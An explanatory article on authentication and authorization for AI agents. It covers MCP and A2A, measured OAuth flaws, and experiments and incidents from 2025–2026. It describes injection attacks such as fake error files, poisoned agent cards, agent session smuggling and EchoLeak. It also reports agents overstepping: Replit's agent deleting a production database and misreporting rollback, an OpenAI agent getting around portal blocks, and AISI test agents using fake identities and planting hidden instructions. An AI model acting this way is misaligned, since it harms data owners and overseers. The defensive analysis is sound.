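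Enterprise-managed authorization moves that decision to the identity provider. It entered the protocol as an extension in November 2025, and the Model Context Protocol project declared it stable in June 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* sets out the sequence:

1. Alice logs in to the host with her work account, and the host receives a signed statement of who she is.
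2. The host's client sends this statement back to the identity provider and asks for access to the records server.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy, which may depend on Alice's role or group. If the policy allows the connection, it issues a temporary grant.
4. The client takes the grant to the records server's authorization server, which checks it and issues an ordinary access token.
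5. The client uses that token to call the records server.

Alice sees no consent page for the records server. In one place, an administrator can see which connections the policy allows and remove any of them, which gives an organisation much of the information it needs for an inventory.

According to the documentation, removing an employee's access takes effect immediately in all clients, but the published sequence only partly supports this. The identity provider checks the policy when it issues a grant, and the client does not contact it again for each tool call. Unless the authorization server also cancels existing tokens, the employee's token keeps working until it expires. Short token lifetimes reduce this problem but do not remove it.

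The policy also controls connections, but the refund attack happens inside a connection. A rule that lets support managers use the records server does not specify which customer's record a particular ticket justifies reading.

Adoption was still limited in mid-2026. The project named Okta as the first identity provider to support the extension. It also named Claude and Visual Studio Code as supporting hosts, and seven services as supporting servers. One of the seven, Atlassian, described its support as a private beta. The extension is never active by default.

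### The revision of 28 July 2026

The most recent revision dealt with a risk of using many servers at once. Alice's host may work with dozens of authorization servers, one of which might belong to an attacker. In a mix-up attack, Alice starts to log in to the attacker's server, which redirects her browser to the genuine authorization server for customer records. She sees a familiar page and approves. The authorization code returns to her client, which still has the attacker's server recorded as the one handling the login and sends the code there. PKCE does not help, because the client sends its secret value along with the code.

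Clients must now record which authorization server should reply and check that it matches the server named in the reply. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) described this as a defence that takes little effort against an attack that is more common when one client uses many servers. But authorization servers "should" include their name, and are not required to. If a server leaves its name out and has not announced that it includes it, the client continues with the login. The project expects to make the name compulsory in a later revision.

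A related change stops clients from reusing their registration details at a different authorization server. The revision also deprecated automatic registration, so new software should avoid it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that deprecated features stay in the protocol for at least twelve months, so servers that rely on automatic registration can keep using it for now.

The revision also removed sessions. Previously, a client opened a session with a remote server, and the server could use the session ID to link requests. Now each request is independent, which makes large services easier to run. If a server must keep track of something across requests, such as a half-finished refund, it gives the model an identifier to include in later calls.

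The model can read this identifier and might repeat it in an email or pass it to another agent. If the server treated the identifier as proof of who was calling, anyone who obtained it could continue Alice's refund. *Security Best Practices* forbids using the identifier as proof of identity. A server that uses authorization must check every request, and the guidance recommends storing each identifier with the user it belongs to.

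The rules on token scopes limit what a client requests at first but let its permissions accumulate. A server should specify which permissions an operation requires, and the client should request only those. When the client later needs another permission, it should request the new one together with those it requested before, so that it does not lose access it may need again. An agent that can read records in the morning may therefore hold a token by evening that also lets it change records and issue refunds. If the server does not specify which permissions it needs, the client requests every permission on the server's published list. Under the protocol, that list is meant to cover only basic functions, but each server's developer decides what to put on it.

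### What remote servers did in practice

In a study dated May 2026, before the July revision, Zhou and colleagues measured how far real servers followed these rules. They used two search engines that index devices and services on the internet, and found 28,715 distinct addresses that looked like MCP servers. They sent each one the protocol's opening message, and 7,973 gave a valid reply. They checked 100 of those manually and found one that was not an MCP server.

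Of the 7,973 live remote servers found, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication, and 2,312 (29.00%) used a fixed token or API key. The remaining 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, more than a year after the protocol adopted it.

Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of the 3,233 open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. They do not say how many they examined, so readers cannot use the result to estimate how many of the 3,233 were dangerous. In one clearly dangerous case, a company had meant its customer-management server for internal use, but anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

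They then tested OAuth servers in detail. Their tool watched logins from Visual Studio Code and altered some of the requests to see whether the server would object, and a researcher confirmed each suspected flaw by hand. All 119 servers had at least one. The flaws fell into four categories:

| Category | What went wrong | Servers affected, of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic registration | A stranger could register a client that received codes at any address, or use an identifier that nobody had registered | 115 |
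| Clients on users' computers | The server did not insist on proper PKCE, or did not show the user where the code would go | 102 |
| Ordinary OAuth mistakes | The server accepted an altered return address, let a code work twice, or did little to detect forged logins | 34 |
| A second login to the service behind | The second login lacked PKCE although the first had it, or an attacker could alter the return address carried through it | 18 |

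The reported total is 325 flaws, although the counts for the individual types add up to 335. Either way, registration flaws and weak protection for clients on users' computers were far more common than the rest.

The most common flaw by far, found on 114 servers, let anyone anonymously register a client with any return address. An attacker could register their own address and send Alice a genuine-looking login link. If she approved it, the server would send her code to the attacker. Automatic registration is partly meant to accept unknown clients, so Alice's safety depends largely on whether the consent page lets her notice the unfamiliar address. On 72 of the 119 servers, the page did not show it.

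One server, which gave agents access to documents and projects, accepted an altered return address and also let the client leave out PKCE. Either flaw alone would have left some protection in place, but together they let an attacker collect a code and exchange it for a token. Another server, used for managing databases, stored the final return address in a value that passed through the user's browser during the second login. An attacker could change that address, and the server would send the code to the new one. The researchers confirmed the flaws without taking over real users' accounts. Their reports led to nine entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

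The results from the 119 servers may not apply to other servers. Zhou and colleagues tested only servers that offered automatic registration, because registering by hand with each one would have taken too long. That reduced 2,428 OAuth servers to 1,118. They then removed duplicates, servers that failed, and 316 that had strict enterprise access controls. The 96.6% rate for registration flaws therefore doesn't cover servers without automatic registration, and the exclusions probably removed many of the better-protected servers. The two search engines also miss servers on private networks, where companies may keep their most sensitive tools.

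Flaws are also common among ordinary OAuth providers. Zhou and colleagues note that Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen (2022) examined 100 of them and found that 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. But MCP servers may be worse in some respects. Attempts to weaken or skip PKCE succeeded at 68.1% of the 119 MCP servers, compared with 43% of the providers that supported PKCE in the 2022 study.

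### Servers that cannot tell their callers apart

A server can complete a login correctly and then let other people use the access it grants. Suppose Alice logs in and the records server saves her database token. If the server uses that token for every later request without checking who sent it, anyone who can reach the server can read customer records with Alice's access, without stealing the token. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this caller identity confusion.

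They looked for the problem in the source code of 6,137 MCP servers from two public collections, all written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Their analysis program located the code that runs when a client calls each tool, then followed every route from there to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or changing a file, and looked for a check on that particular call. Where the code contained a check but its effect was unclear, they ran the server and tested whether an earlier approval was enough to let calls through.

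They classed 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as insecure. Some had no authorization check. Others checked once and saved the result, or kept the approval in memory and applied it inconsistently. It is hard to tell how common each problem was, because a server could fall into more than one class and the detailed breakdown lists 2,554 secure servers, whereas the headline figure implies 3,291. The tool also missed between 8% and 10% of cases in the researchers' tests of how well it detected authorization, so some servers may contain checks that it overlooked.

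One of the servers examined passed a caller's text to Git, a program for managing code, without checking the caller or the text. Git has settings that name other programs to run, so an attacker could use the tool to execute almost any command on the machine. A server for the workplace chat service Slack logged in once with a powerful token and used it for all later calls. Slack could not distinguish an intruder's request from a legitimate one, because both carried the same valid credential.

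Huang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could reach a server after its rightful user had logged in. But many of the projects they studied can run locally over stdio, where only the host can send messages. Under the protocol, these servers should take a credential from their environment, and using it for every request is reasonable when there is only one caller. The same code becomes dangerous when the server is reachable over a network. The 46.4% is therefore the share of projects that lack a check on each call, while Zhou and colleagues' 40.55% is the share of live servers that strangers could reach. An organisation needs to know both how a server checks its callers and where it runs.

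As a remedy, Huang and colleagues proposed tying each approval to a session that the server creates when a client first connects. Four months later, the July revision removed sessions, along with the opening exchange that created them. To get the same protection, servers must now verify the token on every request and use the identity in it to choose which saved credential to apply.

Even that may identify only the person. If Alice's mail agent and refund agent both present tokens issued in her name, a server that checks only the user will treat them as the same caller. Under the July revision, clients should include their name and version in every request, but any program can copy these. To tell the two agents apart, the authorization server has to give each its own client identity and write it into the token, and the MCP server has to check it.

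## April 2025 onward: how agents authenticate to each other

The tools behind an MCP server are mostly ordinary programs. But if the department hires a payments company to run its refund agent, the coordinator agent must deal with another company's agent, whose model determines how to carry out a request. Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for such exchanges on 9 April 2025. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) described it as a complement to MCP with support from more than 50 partner companies.

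Google later donated the project to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source software. Version 1.0, the first stable version, came out in March 2026, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations supported the protocol by April. This figure does not measure how many agents use the protocol.

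### The agent card

Before the coordinator agent can send work to the refund agent, it needs the refund agent's web address and a way to log in. It looks for both in the refund agent's agent card. The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every agent that accepts tasks to make a card available. The card must give the agent's name, description, version and web address, and list its skills, such as "issue refund". The name of the company that runs the agent, the login methods the agent accepts, and digital signatures are optional.

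A request to the refund agent runs as follows:

1. The coordinator agent's program fetches the card, usually from a standard address on the payments company's website.
2. It reads which login methods the refund agent accepts and obtains a credential. A2A leaves this step to other systems, such as an OAuth login.
3. It sends the message "refund £40 on account 17", with the credential attached to the web request that carries the message.
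4. The refund agent's server authenticates the caller and decides whether to allow the request.
5. The refund agent's model reads the message and acts on it. The server returns either an answer or a task with an identifier, which the coordinator agent can use to follow longer work.

Red Hat (2025) explains that the credential travels in the header of each web request, not in the message. The refund agent's model therefore does not need to receive the credential, but the text it does receive contains no proof of who wrote it.

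An agent's A2A card can declare five kinds of login: an API key, a standard web login such as a password or bearer token, OAuth, OpenID Connect (a login standard built on OAuth), and mutual TLS. All five existed before agents did, and only some protect against a stolen credential. Each agent's operator chooses among them, so two agents that both support A2A may differ greatly in how well they identify callers.

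A card can also set separate requirements for each skill. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open-source project for agent collaboration that Cisco started, highlights this as a way to state which scopes each skill needs. The payments company could require one scope for checking a refund's status and another for issuing a refund.

### What each side has to verify

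The specification puts most of the compulsory checks on the agent that receives the request:

| Check | Who makes it | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The other side's web certificate is valid | Calling agent | Recommended |
| The card's signature is valid | Calling agent | Recommended before trusting the card |
| The caller's credential is valid, on every request | Receiving agent | Compulsory |
| The caller may perform this operation | Receiving agent | Compulsory |
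| The caller sees only tasks it has access to | Receiving agent | Compulsory |

These rules are stricter than MCP's, under which authorization remains optional. But the receiving agent authenticates callers using the methods listed on its own card, and the card may omit them. The specification also lets each operator decide what a caller may do, so a refund agent could let any authenticated caller refund any account and still comply with the protocol.

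Tasks need protection because they can last for hours and hold customers' details. In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) stresses that knowing a task's identifier should not be enough to read the task. Ghumare also warns against giving different errors for "this task does not exist" and "you may not see this task", since a stranger could use the difference to learn which tasks exist.

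### Who published the card

A false card can send Alice's refunds to an attacker. The attacker could copy the payments company's card and change only the web address, a trick that Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* calls shadowing. *Card Signing*, from the documentation of the agent framework AG2, notes that someone who alters a card could also remove its login requirement or add skills the real agent lacks.

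A signature exposes such changes. The payments company's program puts the card's fields into a fixed order and removes unnecessary spacing, so that the same card always produces the same text. It then signs that text with a private key. The coordinator agent's program rebuilds the text from the card it received and checks the signature with the matching public key. If an attacker has changed the web address, the check fails. Cards have had a field for signatures since version 0.3 in July 2025, and version 1.0 specified how to produce and check them.

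The Linux Foundation describes signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare disagrees, writing that signing "fixes card integrity" but not identity. Whether a signature proves identity depends on where the public key comes from. A signature may include a web address for the key. If the coordinator agent's program accepts any key it finds there, an attacker can write a false card, sign it with a new key and supply that key's address, and the card will pass the check. The program can identify the payments company only if it already knows which keys or signers to accept. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, an August 2026 article from the vendor API7, calls this a trust policy and treats who published the card as only one of several questions about identity.

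A program that fetches the card directly from the payments company's website already has some evidence of where the card came from, because the website's certificate identifies the site. The signature is more useful when the card comes from a catalogue or a saved copy. Developers have to turn this protection on. In AG2, signing a card and checking a card's signature are separate, optional settings.

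### Which agent is calling, and for which user

The coordinator agent can check the card to learn about the refund agent, but the refund agent still has to identify its caller, and the credential limits how precisely it can do so. If all the department's agents share an API key, the refund agent can tell from the key only which department is calling.

Even a credential unique to the coordinator agent may not show whether Alice asked for the refund. An OAuth token can represent Alice or only the agent, and a card may accept either kind. If the token represents only the agent, the coordinator agent can write "Alice approved this" in its message, but the refund agent cannot check the statement.

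Every A2A message has a role, either "user" or "agent". The specification's examples mark messages from the calling side as "user", but the caller may itself be an agent, so the label does not mean that a person wrote the message or knew about it.

The protocol does let an agent return to the user during a task. If a refund is unusually large, the refund agent can pause the task and ask the coordinator agent to arrange authorization. The coordinator can then pause its own task and pass the request to Alice. The specification recommends delivering any resulting credential directly to the refund agent, because otherwise every agent along the way could read it. Ghumare adds that a credential obtained for one interruption does not automatically cover later messages in the same task. But the specification also lets the calling agent obtain authorization from another agent or service, so a completed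 approval step does not prove that a person approved the request.

### A genuine agent with a bad request

Even if the department and the payments company get all of this right, the mail agent's model may still follow the kettle customer's extra line about account 18. The card is genuine, the refund agent has verified that the mail agent is calling, and the token shows that the mail agent works for Alice. The refund agent would therefore receive the request from the real mail agent, with a valid credential naming Alice.

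An attacker can also put instructions in an agent card, because the coordinator agent's model may read the card's descriptions and examples when it chooses which agent to use. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (March 2026) demonstrated this attack on a system that placed card text directly into the model's input. A signature does not prevent the attack if the attacker runs the agent, because the attacker can sign the malicious card as its rightful publisher.

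### How to calculate reach

An attacker who controls the mail agent's requests can use the mail agent's own permissions and whatever other agents will do for it. An agent's reach is its own permissions plus the reach of every agent that will act on its requests with that agent's own authority. In symbols, if *P*(*a*) is the set of permissions of agent *a*, and *b*, *c* and so on are the agents that act on its requests in this way, then

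*R*(*a*) = *P*(*a*) ∪ *R*(*b*) ∪ *R*(*c*) ∪ …

The sign ∪ means that the sets are combined, counting duplicates once. When two agents accept each other's requests, each one's reach depends on the other's, so a diagram is easier to work from. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a system of agents as a set of points joined by arrows. For calculating reach, an arrow goes from one agent to another if the second will use its own authority at the first one's request. An agent's reach is then its own permissions combined with those of every agent that can be reached by following the arrows from it.

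In the refund deployment, the mail agent has no permission to issue refunds. If the refund agent accepts its requests, an arrow joins the two, and the refund agent's 200 pairs of an action and an account bring the mail agent's reach from 400 to 600. The table shows how each agent's reach grows as arrows are added:

| Agent | Own permissions | Reach if sub-agents obey only the coordinator agent | Reach if the refund agent also obeys every agent | Reach if the coordinator agent also obeys text in sub-agents' replies |
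|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator agent | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mail agent | 400 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Records agent | 400 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Refund agent | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |

The last column is the same for every agent because any sub-agent that can steer the coordinator can use it to reach the others. Permissions stay the same throughout the table, so an administrator who reviewed only those would see no difference between the three cases.

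The calculation also works for people outside the system. The customer has no permissions on any of the 1,000 pairs, but if the mail agent follows instructions in its mail, an arrow runs from the customer to the mail agent, and the customer's reach is at least 400.

Authentication lets the refund agent tell the mail agent from the coordinator agent, but it does not remove any of these arrows. An operator needs that distinction to write a rule that refuses the mail agent's requests. A rule can also narrow an arrow. Suppose the refund agent's server accepts the mail agent's requests only for the twelve accounts with an open ticket. Where the mail agent's reach was 600, it falls to 412. If the refund agent must use the requester's authority instead of its own, the arrow disappears, because the mail agent has no refund permission.

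A model that usually refuses suspicious requests is harder to count as a safeguard. Removing an arrow because of these refusals would be safe only if the model refused such requests almost every time, including when they came from an agent it worked with.

### Experiments on trust between agents

Triedman and colleagues tested whether a sub-agent's report can steer the agent that coordinates it. They ran the frameworks AutoGen and MetaGPT with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and CrewAI with only the two GPT models. None of the agents was malicious. The attacker controlled only a file or web page that the user asked the system to open.

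In the simplest version, the coordinator agent asked a file-reading agent for the contents of a file. The file contained a fake error message stating that the file could be viewed only by running it as a program, followed by code that would give the attacker remote control of the computer. The file-reading agent returned this text as its result, and the coordinator agent told a code-running agent to run the file. The researchers replaced the final step with a harmless signal to count successes.

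In the main test, a web page led the system to download such a file. Triedman and colleagues ran each combination of framework, model, error message and user request ten times, and reported average success rates of 45% to 64%, depending on the framework and how it chose the next agent. This range is approximate, because their separate figures for each model give somewhat higher averages in most cases, up to about 77%. When a single web page contained both the fake error and the code, the average success rate against AutoGen fell to about 20%.

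A model's own caution may do little to protect the group, as GPT-4o's results show. Systems using GPT-4o never ran the harmful code when users directly asked them to, and explicitly refused 72% of the time. But when the code was in a local file and AutoGen's Magentic-One coordinator managed the work, the GPT-4o system ran it in 97% of attempts. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent then ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and added warnings to the code, but reported success to the coordinator, which ordered it to run the code.

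Triedman and colleagues call the sub-agents confused deputies because they relay an attacker's text as if it were a trusted agent's own output. They distinguish the attack from indirect prompt injection, which succeeded at most 1% of the time in their comparison. They tested three existing injection templates, so the result does not show that the systems could resist injection in general. The fake error is also an injection in the broad sense, but the important difference is that it is disguised as the kind of status report that coordinator agents must act on to do their jobs.

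Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested the other direction, in which one agent asks another to do something harmful. They built agents with LangChain and LangGraph and tried to make them install malware on a test computer. They gave 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same harmful command by three routes:

| How the command arrived | Models that ran it at least once, of 18 |
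|---|---|
| The user typed it | 17 |
| The agent found it in a document, as hidden text | 15 |
| Another agent found it in a document and passed it on | 18 |

The figures from Lupinacci and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. A model counted as vulnerable if one run out of as many as 18 succeeded, so "18 of 18" models does not mean that every attempt worked. Fifteen of the models had already failed both other tests, so only three obeyed an agent after resisting the same command elsewhere: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, which had resisted the hidden text, and Llama 4, which had resisted both routes.

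Trust in fellow agents is also only one possible explanation for those three. The second agent's sole job was to carry out instructions from the first, and it received the command without the attacker's surrounding text. It may have obeyed because of its assigned role, or because it saw fewer signs of an attack. Real sub-agents often have the same narrow role, so someone designing a refund agent may need to know the cause only when choosing a remedy. If the role is the cause, telling the model to distrust other agents may do little unless its job also changes.

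Lupinacci and colleagues gave their agents only brief standing instructions because they wanted to test the models without added defences. A carefully built system might do better. Newer models might too, since both experiments used models released by mid-2025. However, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that persistent attackers can still steer more recent models, although their test involved a single email assistant and not a request between agents.

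Neither experiment tested logins between agents. Logins would not have stopped the attacks, because every harmful request came from the agent that was supposed to send requests at that point.

### When the other agent is the attacker

In A2A, an agent may communicate with an agent that belongs to a stranger. In October 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated what a malicious agent could do through an ordinary conversation. The user's agent was a financial assistant that could buy shares, and it sent requests for market news to a research assistant that the attacker controlled.

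In the first demonstration, the research assistant responded to a news request with a series of harmless-looking questions. In its replies, the financial assistant gradually disclosed its standing instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation, which included details of the user's investments. In the second, the research assistant presented extra steps as part of the news request, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. The user would normally see only the final news summary.

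Unit 42 calls the technique agent session smuggling. It reported no success rates and had not seen the attack used outside its tests, so the work shows only that the attack is possible. It also said that A2A itself had no flaw. The protocol lets a remote agent ask for more information during a task, and the financial assistant did what the remote agent asked.

An arrow showing reach can therefore run against the direction of the original request. The financial assistant contacted the research assistant, yet the research assistant gained use of the financial assistant's permission to buy shares. A diagram that shows only which agent calls which would miss that arrow. The same applies if the coordinator agent sends one refund to the payments company and then follows whatever instructions come back.

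Unit 42 recommends signed cards, which help against impostors, but acknowledges that they cannot prevent someone from subverting a trusted agent. It also proposes comparing each message with the user's original request and ending conversations that stray from it, though an attacker could respond by keeping the instructions close to the topic. Unit 42 considers human approval of sensitive actions the most effective defence, if the request for approval appears in a part of the application that no model can write to. Alice would then see the actual account and amount rather than an agent's description of them.

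Once another company runs the refund agent, the department can no longer calculate the full reach of its own agents. A2A is designed to let agents work together without revealing their tools or plans. The card lists the refund agent's skills, but not the permissions behind them or the other agents it may pass requests to. The department would have to ask the payments company for that information. It can still find out which of its own agents contact outside agents, and what its agents can do with the replies.

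## 2025 and 2026: breaches and accidents that turned on an agent's access

Most of the attacks described so far, including those in which one agent misled another, took place in test systems. In 2025 and 2026, organisations began to report cases involving real products, data and people.

An agent's access can do harm in three ways. Access is stolen if someone copies the refund agent's token and issues refunds without the agent. It is hijacked if the kettle customer's message leads the refund agent, which still holds the access, to pay out on account 18. It is used mistakenly if the refund agent pays every open ticket just to clear the queue, with no attacker involved, because the department never wanted anyone to use its access that way. With a bearer token, the refund tool receives the same valid credential in all three cases and cannot distinguish them.

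### EchoLeak, January to June 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the mail and documents that the employee can open and passing what it finds to a language model. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, warned Microsoft that an outsider could use this search to steal data. Microsoft finished its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June under the name EchoLeak.

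To carry out EchoLeak, the attacker only had to send the employee one email containing instructions for the model. Copilot could pick up these instructions along with the employee's own files. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of a familiar attack, in which injected text makes the model put private data into a link to the attacker's server, and the data leaves when someone follows the link. EchoLeak didn't need a click, and it also got past several of Microsoft's filters.

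The attacker never logged in to anything, and Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes the theft as "unauthenticated". Copilot read the data using the employee's permissions. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Aim Labs objected that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to draw on privileged data. The rule David C relayed would have prevented this by reducing the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it was processing.

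Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously.

Willison calls the underlying problem the "lethal trifecta": an assistant has access to private data, reads text from strangers, and can send data out. A record listing all three together would have shown the exposure. An administrator could have filled in the first two from Copilot's purpose, but the third was harder to see because sending data out depended on a flaw that Microsoft had missed.

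### The Replit deletion, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was using Replit's coding agent in what NDTV describes as a 12-day experiment. On 18 July 2025 he reported that the agent had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to SFist (2025), he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

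The agent was working for Lemkin through a connection that let it delete data, and the database carried out its command. Nobody had attacked the agent or stolen a credential. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, which holds live data, and that this "should never be possible".

Both of Lemkin's instructions existed only as text for the model to interpret, and no rule in the database enforced the freeze.

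The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but a model can write such an explanation whether or not it describes what happened, so the remark is weak evidence about the cause.

After the incident, Replit began automatically separating development and production databases and added a mode in which the agent can plan changes without touching live code. The agent had been doing development work with permission to delete production data. Anyone who had recorded which database it was connected to, and with what rights, could have seen the problem.

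### The Salesloft Drift theft, August 2025

Drift is an AI chatbot that many companies use on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to Salesforce, where many of them keep their customer records. Each connection gave Drift an OAuth access token. Drift also had refresh tokens, which an application exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire, so a short access token lifetime does little against a thief who also has a refresh token.

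Google's security researchers found that an unidentified group had stolen these tokens and used them to copy data from companies' Salesforce accounts from at least 8 to 18 August 2025. Salesforce treated the thieves' requests as coming from Drift, whose access each customer had approved. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. The thieves did not have to mislead the chatbot's model, and the same method would have worked against an ordinary program that held such tokens.

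ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) lists support cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities among the data copied from Salesforce. It adds that the attackers were looking for keys to Amazon's cloud services and tokens for the data service Snowflake. People sometimes paste such secrets into support cases, so permission to read those cases could give access to systems that nobody had connected to Drift.

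Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft announced a "security issue" on 20 August and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the existing tokens. The announcement did not mention that tokens had been stolen. Google disclosed the theft on 26 August.

Customers who acted on the first notice might have checked only Salesforce. The cloud security company Wiz reports that on 9 August the attackers also used stolen tokens to enter a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes through a separate Drift connection for email. Google, Salesforce and Salesloft revoked the tokens they controlled, and customers were advised to replace the credentials of every outside application connected to Drift.

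To follow that advice, a company needs to know everything its copy of Drift was connected to and what each token allowed. If it had listed these connections and permissions before August, it would have seen that an outside supplier had standing access to its customer records.

### The Medicare portal, June 2026

On 18 June 2026, US time, OpenAI's researchers gave an agent a question about public spending on medicine. The agent ran on an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

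In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said the agent met repeated blocks and found a way around them. The portal never authenticated the agent as any user. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had exploited the public reporting interface "without a private account or password". The model read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way back in.

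Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the data consisted of aggregated statistics. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that he also said the system had not been compromised in any way. This second claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's notice, since an outsider who can write files to a government server has compromised it to some degree. His description of the data has better support, although the investigation was still under way when he spoke.

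OpenAI did not notice the intrusion at the time. Its security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed a Services Australia address for tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then examined how everyone had handled the case. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting within a fixed time.

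In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), Ax Sharma of Manifold Security argues that if OpenAI could not see in real time that its own agent was probing someone else's system, other organisations should assume that they cannot either, unless they monitor what their agents do.

OpenAI could have seen the exposure in a record stating that this agent could send requests to outside websites, lacked the normal safeguards, and had no monitoring that would raise an alarm while it worked. Services Australia could not have seen it this way, because the agent belonged to someone else and would not have appeared in any inventory of the agency's own agents.

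### The AI Security Institute's test runs, July 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test how well models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it tested seven models in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions, across ten of those runs, by agents that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations.

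Anthropic's Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, taking 17 of the actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one of its 35 runs, taking two. These rates are a poor guide to how the models generally behave, because one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent produced most of the actions.

In the most serious sequence, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people and left hidden instructions where it expected other people's AI tools to find them. Mistaken use of access at AISI could therefore have led to hijacked access elsewhere. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on people being watchful.

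AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, which is common in such tests. The agents did not break out of their isolated machines, and AISI had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in runs with adequate instructions. AISI is not certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

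The agent created its accounts under the names of people who did not exist, so an inventory that listed only the credentials AISI had issued would have missed them. One agent left public messages telling others how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The account name alone would no longer be enough to identify which run was responsible for an action.

AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The institute already had finer network controls in all its other evaluations, and it now requires an active justification for any grant of internet access. Recording the purpose (downloading tools) next to the permission (access to the whole internet) would have shown the mismatch.

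The problem also occurred in other evaluations. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that two outside testers had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. It emphasised that such tests sometimes use lowered safeguards and do not show how its models ordinarily behave in public use.

### Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic, October 2026

In the last of these cases, Cathedral, a security start-up, used AI agents to look for ways into Anthropic's business systems. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reported on 26 October that the agents had found paths into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems. They got in through flaws in third-party software that Anthropic used for sales and administration.

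According to Cathedral, its agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed that they had reached a limited amount of internal information. It said that its source code, its models' weights and users' conversations with Claude were safe, and that it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. It also said its monitoring had detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it had blocked the access the same day. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) gives both accounts, drawing on the Washington Post.

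The companies disagree mainly about how much the intrusion mattered and whether it was proper. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said Cathedral had broken the rules of its programme for outside security researchers, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Cathedral, a security start-up, benefits if the finding seems dramatic, and Anthropic benefits if it seems modest. But their descriptions of the data are compatible, because salaries and private messages are sensitive for the staff concerned even if they are a small part of what Anthropic has to protect.

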